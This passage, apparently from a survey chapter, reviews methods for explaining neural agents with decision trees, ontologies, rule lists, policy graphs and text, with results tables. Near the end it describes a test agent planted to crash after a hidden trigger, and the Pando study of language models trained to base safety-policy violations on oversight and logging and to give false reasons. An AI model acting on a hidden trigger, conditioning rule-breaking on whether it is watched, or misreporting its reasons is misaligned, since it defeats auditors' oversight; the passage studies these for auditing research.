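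Confalonieri and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers, each a network with one hidden layer. One predicts loan decisions and the other predicts heart disease. They wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes for each, then extracted small, medium and large trees with and without it. The largest trees had at most 30 tests. Averaged over the three sizes, the results were:

| Network | Fidelity, plain Trepan | Fidelity, Trepan Reloaded | Accuracy, plain Trepan | Accuracy, Trepan Reloaded |
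|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 92.75% | 92.64% | 82.43% | 80.87% |
| Heart disease | 89.25% | 88.17% | 86.02% | 82.80% |

Using the ontology reduced the tree's fidelity to the network by about one applicant in 900 for loans and one patient in 93 for heart disease. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, an earlier version of the paper, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) argue that such a small loss is well worth a more understandable explanation. They point out that anyone who refused any loss would have to keep the original network and remain unable to understand it.

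But these averages don't show how the trees changed. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not test either. Credit history disappeared from the small tree for loans, which starts with gender.

This tree could mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the network discriminates. The ontology helped put gender at the top, so gender's position is poor evidence that the network relies on it more than on other features. The absence of credit history from the tree is no evidence that the network ignores it. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest using extracted trees to find bias, such as gender bias. Plain Trepan seems safer for that purpose, because it chooses tests only by how well they separate the network's decisions.

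Average fidelity can hide an omission like this when one decision is much more common than the other. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants have a clean credit history, and the network approves all of them and refuses everyone else. A tree that cannot test credit history could approve every applicant and still have a fidelity of 90 per cent. It would get every refusal wrong and convey none of the 0.47 bits of information in the network's decision.

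The tree can also use other features in place of the missing one. If most people with a bad credit history also have a low income, a test on income will reproduce many of the refusals and raise fidelity further. An applicant who used this tree to find out how to get a loan would try to earn more, even though only a better credit history would change the network's decision.

Leaving speed out of the braking ontology would be much easier to notice. A tree that tests only the gap cannot exceed 75 per cent fidelity, whatever its size. An engineer would probably investigate a loss that large, but not one of a tenth of a percentage point. A simple check is to extract a second tree without the ontology and see which features appear only in that tree.

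### The study of 63 people

In the user study, 63 people watched a short video about decision trees and then answered questions about trees for either loans or heart disease. Each person saw trees built with and without the ontology, without knowing which were which. They classified cases, judged statements about the tree, and looked for an action that would change a decision.

| Task | Correct, plain Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Mean time, plain Trepan | Mean time, Trepan Reloaded |
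|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
| Find a way to change the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

People were also more confident in their answers with the ontology trees and rated them as easier to understand. The ontology trees had a slightly simpler structure, but Confalonieri and colleagues still found a benefit in the first two tasks after allowing for this. In the third task, the improvement in correct answers was clear only for loans.

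If these results are reliable, the gain in understanding outweighs the loss of fidelity. The formula given earlier combines the two into a reader's chance of predicting the network's decision correctly. With fidelity averaged over both networks, that chance for people classifying cases is about 80 per cent with plain Trepan and 86 per cent with Trepan Reloaded.

The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Of the 63, 28 had a PhD and 47 already knew something about decision trees. Weyde (2020), in *Understandable Explanations for Black-Box Models*, adds that participants chose which of the two subjects to answer questions about. These facts don't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of tree, because the same people used both, but they do make the results a poor guide to how well the general public would do.

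A more serious problem is that the study had only six pairs of trees, one for each combination of subject and size. Its statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not for chance differences between individual trees, so one or two unusually awkward plain trees could account for much of the effect.

The study also can't show that general concepts were what helped, because the ontology removed some features altogether. One example question is whether a woman's level of education can affect the outcome. A reader given a loan tree built from the ontology could answer "no" by noticing that education doesn't appear in it. The researchers scored answers against the tree, so "no" would count as correct even if the network used education.

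### A larger repeat with medical data

In *Improving decision trees with domain ontologies*, Llugiqi (2022) repeated the study with 234 people and trees for four diseases. For heart disease and breast cancer, she wrote small ontologies by hand and used the original adjusted gain. For all four diseases, she also extracted ontologies from SNOMED CT, a large standard medical terminology.

The original rule did not work with the SNOMED CT ontologies. Features such as "exercise-induced angina" had no narrower concepts under them in the hierarchy, so Llugiqi's calculation gave them all an adjusted gain of zero. If she had counted ⊥ as Confalonieri and colleagues do, the features would all have received the same weight, and the ontology would not have changed their ranking. She therefore used a different score, which favours concepts with many links to others and concepts just below them in the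 hierarchy.

| Task | Correct, plain Trepan | Correct, hand-made ontology and original rule | Correct, SNOMED CT and new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| Judge a statement | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Find a way to change the outcome | 43% | 40% | 61% |

With the original rule, people did slightly worse in two tasks and much worse at judging statements. They classified cases in 38 seconds on average, compared with 76 for plain Trepan, but a few very slow responses probably inflated the Trepan average, which has a standard deviation of 334 seconds. Llugiqi concludes that people gave more correct answers with the SNOMED CT trees, but of the three tasks, this is true only of finding a way to change the outcome.

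The plain Trepan figures in this comparison combine all four diseases, while those for the hand-made ontologies cover only two, so some of the difference may come from the diseases and the people who answered questions about them. The repeat study makes the original improvement look less dependable, but because of this mismatch it doesn't refute the original study.

Llugiqi also measured fidelity on seven medical datasets. When she multiplied information gain by the new score, fidelity rose on three, fell on two and stayed the same on two. The largest rise was for heart disease, from 73.3333 to 87.0968 per cent. That dataset has 303 patients, too few for one test set to produce both percentages, so she must have scored the trees on different test sets. The largest fall was for hepatitis, from 76.7 to 66.7 per cent, equivalent to three patients in 30. These small, mixed results give little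 reason to expect an ontology to improve fidelity.

### Grouping related features

*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) uses background knowledge to group features instead of ranking them. When several features carry nearly the same information, an ordinary tree may pick one almost arbitrarily, making it look more important than the others. Concept Tree is a version of Trepan whose tests can combine conditions only on features from the same group.

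Renard and colleagues tested a concept-based method, Concept Tree, on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, which experts had sorted into eight groups such as housing and the labour market. They used it to explain a random forest that predicted whether unemployment would fall. When each test combined up to three conditions, Concept Tree had a fidelity of 76 per cent, compared with 72 for plain Trepan. With one condition per test, Concept Tree had 65 per cent and Trepan had 74. The standard deviations were between 4 and 9 percentage points, so neither difference is conclusive.

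The lower figure for single conditions is surprising because every indicator belongs to a group, so the grouping alone excludes none of them. The likely cause is another rule, which lets a tree use each group only once on any path. After one test on the labour market, the tree can't test a second labour-market indicator on that path, however informative it is. Renard and colleagues say this restriction is probably too severe. They used expert judgement to assess the trees' readability and did not test readers.

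### Adding a concept to the braking tree

Trepan Reloaded and Concept Tree change which features a tree uses, but don't add new ones. They may sometimes find a better tree than plain Trepan does, but they can't improve on the most faithful tree of a given size and form that the original features allow. A new concept can allow a more faithful tree of the same size and form, as the added features did for the drone trees described earlier.

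For the braking car, one added concept is enough:

```
Is the car too fast for the gap?
   yes -> brake
   no  -> do not brake
```

If "too fast for the gap" means that speed exceeds the gap, this two-leaf tree matches the network in every state, which even the 50-leaf staircase does not. Trepan Reloaded would almost certainly choose the new concept, because its information gain is 1 bit, compared with 0.189 bits for the best test on the gap. The gap would come first only if the ontology had about 40 concepts under the gap.

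The tree is this simple because the concept's definition contains the whole rule. To choose that definition, an engineer has to know or guess what the explanation was supposed to reveal. The engineer would also need separate code to calculate the concept, because standard OWL can't make this comparison.

A sensible guess can be wrong. An engineer might reason that braking distance grows with the square of speed, and define "too fast for the gap" as x² > y, where x is speed and y is the gap. The tree would look exactly the same, but it would disagree with the network whenever the gap was between x² and x:

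```
disagreement = area between y = x² and y = x = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6
```

The tree's fidelity would be 83.3 per cent. At a speed of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, for example, the network brakes but the tree predicts it won't. A reader who saw only the tree could not tell which definition it used. Testing the tree against the network would expose the error, and the engineer could use the states where they disagreed to help correct the definition.

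A computer can sometimes find the definition. *Towards Knowledge-driven Distillation and Explanation of Black-box Models* (Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues, 2021) proposes defining a concept by a score. Each simpler yes-or-no concept that holds adds its weight to the total, and the defined concept applies if the total reaches a threshold. The paper's example is a Florida score sheet for criminal sentencing. Possession of cocaine as the main offence counts for 16 points and a moderate injury to a victim for 18, and prison is compulsory if the total exceeds 44. Standard algorithms can learn such weights from examples.

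A concept of this type could describe the braking network using five intervals each for speed and gap. It would add a point for each threshold (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) that speed exceeds, subtract a point for each that the gap exceeds, and predict braking if the total was at least 1. This single definition has a fidelity of 90 per cent, the highest possible with those intervals. But the algorithm would produce only the weights, so somebody would still have to recognise that they mean roughly "too fast for the gap".

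Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues expect weighted sums to be harder to read at first than trees, but to show more clearly which factors count for or against a decision. They planned a user study to compare the two.

### Concepts in robot policies

The Trepan Reloaded experiments were on classifiers, but *ConceptTree* (2026), a different method from the 2019 Concept Tree, uses concepts in a policy for robots that handle objects. It learns a set of concepts and calculates their values for the current situation, and can also use earlier values. A decision tree then tests one concept at a time and selects a skill for the robot.

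This tree is part of the policy, so it shows exactly which skill follows from a set of concept values. However, it does not show how the system calculated those values, and its labels need the same kind of testing as those of the concept detectors described earlier. For example, a concept labelled "object held" might indicate only that the gripper is closed.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* keeps the original features and uses a language model to turn the extracted tree into a readable explanation of the agent. This avoids losing features that an ontology has no concept for, but the language model may describe the tree's tests incorrectly.

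Confalonieri and Guizzardi point out that methods that link a network to an ontology generally need a suitable ontology to exist already. One is more likely to exist in medicine than for a new type of robot. An engineer who wanted to use Trepan Reloaded on a policy would need an ontology that covered every input the policy receives, because the tree could never test an input missing from the ontology.

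## What other designs lose less and stay readable?

A surrogate has to match an already trained network. Designers can avoid some of the mismatch by changing the agent itself, or by explaining it with something other than a tree or an ontology. The main options are letting a tree control the agent, using readable rules to control neural skills, drawing a graph of the agent's behaviour, and answering people's questions in words or video. All of these still lose information, but in different places.

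### Making the tree the policy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and a person relying on it can't tell which. Rudin also argues that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features, contrary to the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She therefore wants people to train readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions such as bail.

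For an agent, following this advice means letting a tree choose the actions, so there is no network to misdescribe. Such a tree is hard to train because reinforcement learning usually follows a gradient, which measures how return would change if each parameter changed slightly. That gradient is usually zero for a hard tree's thresholds. Soft trees avoid this problem but can perform much worse once converted to hard ones.

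SYMPOL, the method that *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* introduces, uses a hard tree throughout. It starts with a full tree of fixed depth, in which each node has a weight and a threshold for every feature. To choose an action, each node uses only the feature with the largest weight. If that feature's value is x and its threshold is t, the node's answer is:

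```
answer = round(σ(x − t))
```

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that soft trees use. At a speed of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, σ(0.2) is 0.550, which rounds to 1, or "yes". Raising the threshold to 0.51 gives 0.547, which also rounds to 1, so the output doesn't change. SYMPOL uses a "straight-through" gradient, which means it rounds when calculating the action but ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient. The gradient therefore reflects the change from 0.550 to 0.547, and training can adjust the threshold. The choice of feature works in the same way. The gradient is only approximate, but the rewards always come from an ordinary tree that people can read.

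SYMPOL trains this tree with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. A neural network estimates the expected return, but only during training, so nobody needs to read it to understand the policy. Training a tree this way is unstable because a change near the root can send many states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience before each update as training continues, up to 128 times the initial amount.

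### What a tree policy gains and loses

The researchers compared SYMPOL with trees that they fitted to trained networks, using a maximum depth of 5 or 8:

| | SYMPOL | Extracted tree, depth 5 | Extracted tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Return in Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Return in Mountain Car (continuous) | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
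| Return in Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Return in Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Average number of nodes | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | |

SYMPOL clearly beat the extracted trees in Pendulum and Lunar Lander, with fewer nodes on average. In the other three tasks the differences were smaller, and the deeper extracted tree did slightly better in two.

To measure information loss, the researchers compared each trained model's return in validation with the final, readable policy's return in new test episodes, then divided the difference by the variation between runs. The average result was 3.4 for extracted trees of depth 5, 2.5 for those of depth 8, and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL was less consistent than its average suggests, because its results ranged from −1.04 to 0.47 across the five tasks and nearly cancelled out. SYMPOL has no conversion step, so converting the tree can't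 have caused these differences. The claim that it loses nothing between training and reading rests on that design, not on this statistic.

SYMPOL loses performance instead. In Lunar Lander, the neural network scored 241 and SYMPOL scored −57, even though the task has only a few meaningful features, the kind of data on which Rudin expects readable models to do well. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a thesis by SYMPOL's lead developer, acknowledges that tree-based models succeed on tabular data but have significant limitations in reinforcement learning, images and text. This is the usual reply to Rudin. She claims only that sacrificing performance for readability is often unnecessary, so Lunar Lander doesn't refute her, but an engineer can't assume that a readable policy will perform as well as a neural network.

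Some trees do well on Lunar Lander. As described earlier, an oblique tree of depth 2 solved it, although its tests were harder to understand, and an ordinary tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned 233. SYMPOL did poorly there using a small tree that tests one feature at a time. These tests work better when the features are categories, such as whether a square contains a wall. In one grid world, where the agent must get through a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

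In another grid world, reading the actual policy let researchers predict a failure. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. The researchers concluded that it would fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck when they moved the lava and the goal to random positions. Agents with neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by looking at their weights. After training on random layouts, SYMPOL produced a new tree that included tests for the goal and solved the varied task.

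With a surrogate tree, the researchers would have had to check whether the network also had the fault. In the earlier simplified Pong example, only the tree had it.

### Pruning a large tree

An engineer can also start with a large extracted tree and shrink it while checking its return. Ringer and Tokic did this with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The safest edit is to merge two neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which changes no predictions. Their other methods limit the tree's depth, replace branches in which one action dominates, or remove the nodes the agent visits least often.

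The last of these methods worked best in most tasks. It runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, removes a batch of rarely visited nodes and measures the return again. If the return drops too far, it restores the batch and tries smaller ones. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, and the engineer allows a drop of 5 per cent per step and 20 per cent in total. The first pruned tree must have a return of at least 190, and no later tree may fall below 160.

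These are some of the trees from one run on a version of Lunar Lander with continuously variable thrust:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree kept most of the original return and did better than the trees with 116 and 126 leaves. SYMPOL's Lunar Lander trees were about the same size and earned much less, which suggests that pruning a large tree can work better than training a small one. But the two studies used different versions of the task, so the comparison is rough. The returns also varied so much between episodes that a harmful edit could pass testing by luck.

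Removing rarely visited nodes is risky for an overseer who cares about rare situations. A branch for emergency stops might handle one state in 10,000. If no emergency happens during the test runs, the algorithm can delete the branch without lowering the return. Pruning also makes the tree less useful for explaining the original network, because the algorithm checks how each edit affects the return but not whether the tree still chooses the same actions as the network. A pruned tree makes more sense as a replacement for the network, but even then somebody should test the rare cases separately.

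### Readable rules that choose neural skills

A policy that covers every small movement needs many rules. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) divides the policy into two levels to avoid this. Its system, NEXUS, has several neural networks, each trained for one skill, and a short list of rules that selects a skill at every step.

One test was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The rules are:

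```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board -> surface
otherwise, if an enemy is close             -> fight enemies
otherwise, if a diver is available          -> rescue divers
otherwise                                   -> fight enemies
```

The NEXUS list has four rules with four conditions, and a typical decision takes three checks. NUDGE, an earlier method with rules for individual movements, needed 16 rules with 46 conditions for the same game, and about 24 checks per decision. However, the NEXUS count covers only the top level and leaves out the neural networks inside the skills, where much of the complexity has moved.

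A language model drafts these rules from the game's manual, together with a separate reward for each skill, and a person checks and corrects the result. Because the rules aren't extracted from a trained network, they describe exactly how the agent chooses a skill. The rewards are also readable, but they show only what each skill was meant to achieve. An overseer can predict that the submarine will try to surface when oxygen is low, but can't tell whether it will hit a shark on the way up. Fitting a surrogate tree to each skill would provide some of this information, with the same errors as any other extracted tree.

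A second version of NEXUS has only two rules with three conditions and is simpler than the first by every count in the paper, but a reader learns less from it about what the agent will do. Its rules determine which skills are allowed, and a neural network picks one of them. Fighting is always allowed, so when oxygen is low the submarine may surface or fight, and the rules don't determine which.

The division didn't generally reduce performance. Both versions were competitive with ordinary neural agents, and in Seaquest they scored higher and rescued more divers than the ordinary agents, which concentrated on shooting. When Emunds and colleagues removed all the enemies from Seaquest, the ordinary agents did badly even though the game was now easier, while both rule-based versions improved.

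These agents received object positions directly. An agent that worked from the screen would also need an object detector, and it would apply its rules to the detector's mistakes as if they were facts. Emunds and colleagues left a study with human readers for future work, so the evidence for calling NEXUS readable is the length of its rules.

### Policy graphs

The tree and rules described so far specify an action or a skill but not what happens next. A policy graph includes both. Each node represents a group of similar states, and each arrow represents an action that takes the agent from one group to another. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe the graph as a combination of two sets of probabilities:

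```
P(action, next node | node) = P(action | node) × P(next node | node, action)
```

The first factor on the right describes the policy, and the second describes how the environment responds. An engineer can estimate both by counting events in a record of the agent's behaviour, without access to the network.

An early version, the Abstract Policy Graphs of *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had no descriptions in words. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, add them with a method called CAPS:

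1. Record up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, with an estimate of the future return from each state.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to arrange similar states into a hierarchy of groups, from a few large ones to many small ones.
3. Choose the level of the hierarchy that has the best balance between accuracy and size.
4. Draw the arrows and calculate their probabilities.
5. Label each group with phrases that a person has written, such as "moving left quickly", if they hold for enough of its states.

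In the third step, CAPS chooses the level with the lowest score:

```
score = value error + average action entropy + λ × number of nodes
```

The value error is high if the graph's arrows give a poor estimate of future return. The action entropy is high if the agent often takes different actions within the same group. The engineer uses λ to set how heavily the score penalises large graphs.

For Mountain Car, one node is labeled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly". The graph shows that the agent never accelerates there, needs about 47 more steps to reach the goal and has no chance of failing. A tree that showed only the action would leave out the steps remaining and the chance of failure.

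The loss comes from grouping the states. If a node gives braking a probability of 50 per cent, a reader can't tell whether the network always brakes in half of the node's states or brakes with that probability in each of them. The same is true of a leaf in a decision tree.

Grouping can also create paths through the graph that never happen. Suppose cars from a side street always enter a node slowly, while cars from a motorway enter the same node fast, and only the fast ones skid. The graph has an arrow from the side street to the shared node and another from that node to skidding. A reader following the arrows would wrongly conclude that a car from the side street might skid.

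### Can people read a policy graph?

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS on 163 online workers. Each worker saw one picture from Mountain Car, and most also saw a CAPS graph, an Abstract Policy Graph, or a graph from an earlier clustering method by Zahavy and colleagues. They had to find the node that matched the picture. The researchers then told them which node was correct and asked them to predict the agent's next action.

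| Explanation | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | | 3% | |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' graph | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

According to the paper's abstract, 80 per cent of people interpreted the policy correctly using CAPS, compared with 10 per cent using the next best method. The detailed results support a smaller but still large advantage, 70 per cent against 16 per cent.

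People without a graph scored far below the 33 per cent they would have got by guessing among three actions. Most of them probably expected the car to accelerate towards the goal, but the agent often has to do something else to build up momentum. CAPS corrected this mistake, which is more impressive than helping people who simply had no idea.

However, CAPS was the only method whose nodes had descriptions in words. The study therefore shows the value of good labels more clearly than the value of CAPS's way of grouping states. The study also used only three pictures, which the researchers selected, and asked about one action at a time. It didn't test whether people could use the graph to understand the policy as a whole.

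CAPS can also test "what if" questions by forcing the agent to take a different action and reporting how this changes the time needed and the chance of failure. In a second study, 21 of 44 people became more confident that they understood the Mountain Car agent after using this tool, and eight became less confident. These are self-ratings, so they don't show that people's understanding improved.

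### Letting the graph act

One way to test a policy graph is to let it control an agent. A program finds the node that contains the current state, picks an action according to the probabilities on that node's arrows, observes the new state and repeats. *Policy graphs in action* builds surrogate agents this way, reports that they behave much like the originals, and treats this similarity as evidence for the explanations.

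Such a test can expose a bad graph, but passing it is weaker evidence of a good one, because different actions can earn a similar return. Liu and colleagues compared the actions directly over about 2,000 steps and found that CAPS's fidelity was similar to or better than that of the two older methods in four of five tasks. The exception was a simple grid world, where the Abstract Policy Graph could in effect memorise the action for each state.

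Neither test checks the graph's predictions about what happens next. When the graph controls an agent, the environment supplies the next state, so the program never uses the graph's prediction. An engineer has to compare the predicted next nodes with the real ones separately. In the side-street example, the engineer has to check sequences of several steps, because each arrow is correct by itself.

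Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe reliability and interpretability as separate goals that tend to conflict. More nodes usually make a graph more accurate but harder to read. They also warn that an algorithm may divide states at arbitrary thresholds, so the cutoff for a label such as "sugar high" could mean nothing to a doctor.

Their own method adds possible goals to the graph, such as delivering soup. A person proposes a goal, and the method estimates how strongly the agent's behaviour at each node points towards it. Readers can then use the graph to explain why the agent acts as well as what it does. But the method only considers goals that someone has proposed, so parts of the graph that fit none of them remain unexplained.

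### Explanations in words

A language model can turn a surrogate into sentences, but it needs reliable information about the particular agent. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* first uses DAgger to extract a decision tree. When someone asks about a decision, the system gives the language model only the path from the tree's root to the relevant leaf. The explanation is therefore local, even though the tree covers the whole policy.

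One task was a simulated search and rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both an unexplored room and some rubble. If every test on the decision path checks whether rooms have been explored, the engineer is probably exploring. If the path includes tests for rubble, the engineer may be going to clear it.

The researchers used agents with known strategies so that they could check the explanations. For an agent that explored first, they looked at moves that either strategy could have produced. GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 90 per cent of cases when it was given the tree's path, but never when it was given a list of the agent's recent states and actions instead. Without the path, its explanations were based on the assumption that an agent in a rescue task would always put rescue first, so they described what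 a sensible agent might do instead of what this one was doing.

In a study, 29 people predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. Their odds of being right were about four times as high with explanations based on the tree's path as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on states and actions. This suggests that an explanation without the tree could be worse than none.

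Yet participants did not significantly prefer the more useful explanations to those based on states and actions. In interviews, some said an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also failed to identify false statements reliably. Fluent explanations can therefore hide errors, so someone has to check them before readers see them.

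### Turning the words back into rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. The system uses a language model only to convert a person's question into a database search. Another program groups the matching states and describes them with a fixed template, such as "Throughput is Low and Tilt is High". The researchers also tried language models for this step, but the models left out some information.

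The system then converts the text back into rules. If the same description appears under two actions, the rules favour the action the agent took more often in those states. If a state fits none of the descriptions, the rules use the closest one. Terra and colleagues can measure how often the rules match the network and what return the agent earns when the rules control it.

For Mountain Car, rules with five levels for each feature, from very low to very high, matched the network's actions in 91.6 per cent of recorded states and reached the goal in some episodes. For cart-pole, rules with only two levels, high and low, matched about 73 per cent of actions, while guessing between the two possible actions would match about half. The cart-pole rules may sound plausible, but they were far too vague to balance the pole and earned on average only 17 per cent of the highest return.

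An older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, produced no description for these two tasks. It also used only two levels, high and low, and some actions were recorded with every combination of levels, so there was no condition to report. The information was lost when the numbers were converted to words, before any sentences were written.

The researchers also tested the system on a simulated phone network in which agents adjust the tilt of antennas. Rules with six levels matched 80.2 per cent of the neural network's actions and earned a reward of 10.10, while rules with two levels matched 70.4 per cent and earned 10.88. The neural network itself earned 11.08. An operator who wants to replace the neural network might choose the two-level rules, but the six-level rules describe it better.

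These scores may overstate how well a person could use the text. A program can calculate which description is closest to an unfamiliar state, but someone reading a list of 20 conditions would probably have to guess. The test measures what the text contains, so finding out what people learn from it would still require a study with readers.

### Video clips on request

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for examples of an agent's behaviour. They use drop-down menus to choose a starting situation, an ending situation and sometimes a condition in between. For a car on a simulated motorway, they might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The system translates the request into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and finds clips that satisfy it.

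The menus allow 30,000 queries about the motorway, and people don't have to read logic to use them. In a study, 38 people without special training answered six questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. About 90 per cent gave the right answer to four of the questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or ignoring the condition in between.

A second study tested whether the system helps people find faults. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in a certain position next to another car in lane 2, and then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students looked for the event that triggered the change. Eight could make their own queries, and five watched clips an algorithm selected as important. The students who made queries did better, and the researchers saw them form and test theories about the fault. The groups were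 too small to show how large the benefit is.

A clip records what the agent did, so it can't misdescribe the agent the way a surrogate can. But the user has to work out the general rule from a few examples. Someone who sees four clips of safe lane changes may wrongly conclude that the car always changes lanes safely if the dangerous ones weren't shown.

The user also has to ask the right question. A person who never searches for cars side by side in lane 2 could use the system for hours without discovering the fault. Participants wanted to search by speed and by distance from other cars, but the menus didn't include either. A search also finds nothing if the situation was never recorded, as when someone searches for January clips of the cooling agent that has run only in summer. An empty result doesn't show that the agent would handle the situation safely.

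## Can either method explain a large language model?

No one has explained a whole large language model with a decision tree or an ontology. A small tree can describe a model's answers to one narrow question when the input is a short list of named facts. Researchers have extracted huge vocabularies of concepts from inside language models, but these vocabularies don't include rules for what the model will do.

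### A language model as a policy

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. When the model acts as an agent, such as an assistant that manages someone's files, its text includes its instructions, the user's messages and the results of its earlier actions. This text is the state, and the model is a stochastic policy. Its actions are sequences of tokens, such as a reply or a command to delete a file:

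```
P(action | text) = P(token 1 | text) × P(token 2 | text, token 1) × ...
```

Two features describe the braking car, but no similarly short list describes a text. A tree could test single tokens, for example "Is the 57th token 'delete'?", but one extra word at the start would shift all the later tokens and could send the text down a different branch. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so almost every long text the agent receives is new to it.

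Fidelity is also harder to define. Two replies can mean the same thing in different words, while adding "not" to a reply can reverse its meaning, so someone has to decide which differences count. Rao's theorem implies that any explanation significantly simpler than the model is wrong for at least one text, whatever they decide.

An engineer could give the tree more meaningful tests, such as "Does the user want this file deleted?" But another language model would probably have to answer that question from the text, and its mistakes would carry over into the tree.

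### Recovering a planted tree

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training language models to follow known decision trees. It tests whether tools that look inside a model help predict its decisions. Each model receives ten named fields and answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. In another scenario, the question is whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight, the estimated risk and whether logging is on.

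The researchers drew a random tree of depth 1 to 4 for each model. A tree of depth 3 uses three of the ten fields, and every path tests all three. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions, and kept only models that were more than 95 per cent accurate in validation. Some models were also trained to give the true reason for each answer, some to give a false reason based on fields their tree doesn't use, and the rest to give no reason. There were 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of reason, or 720 in total.

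For each test, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers that the rule predicted correctly, which makes it a measure of fidelity:

| Added to the ten examples | Models giving no reasons | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
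|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each field affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no". It was the most useful tool when the model's own reasons were false or missing. In those cases, with three examples instead of ten, it raised the score by about ten percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, which find concepts in a model's activations, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did circuit tracing, which is meant to map how parts of the model combine to produce an answer.

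Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their votes on each new input. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent for the three groups of models without using the models' internals. The program had an advantage because its design correctly assumed that the hidden rule was a tree, but it beat most of the tools, and relevance patching scored only 0.2 points higher on models that gave false reasons.

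With relevance patching, the accuracy of models that gave no reasons fell from 96.6 per cent at depth 1 to 60.8 per cent at depth 4. The less common answer made up at least 40 per cent of each tree's decisions, so always predicting the more common one could score up to 60 per cent. Deeper trees are harder partly because a tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. At depth 4, relevance patching still raised the score for naming the fields that mattered from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100.

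The other tools mostly detected which field they were applied to, not whether the model used it. Scores based on sparse autoencoders did no better than chance at separating the fields in the rule from the rest. An AI research agent then spent 25.5 hours trying 78 ways to improve the results, and its best method beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

These results show that even when a tiny tree describes a language model almost perfectly, current tools often fail to recover it. Zhong and colleagues argue that auditing real models is probably harder still. In their experiments, every relevant fact appears in a named field, whereas a real assistant might respond to something nobody has named, such as a user's tone. However, a real auditor could choose which questions to ask, which might make the job easier. The evidence against sparse autoencoders is weaker than it looks, because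 the researchers used ready-made ones instead of training them on the models with planted rules.

### A dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features, the closest thing to an ontology that researchers have extracted from inside a language model. As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of activations. The sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that describes this list as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the calculation:

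```
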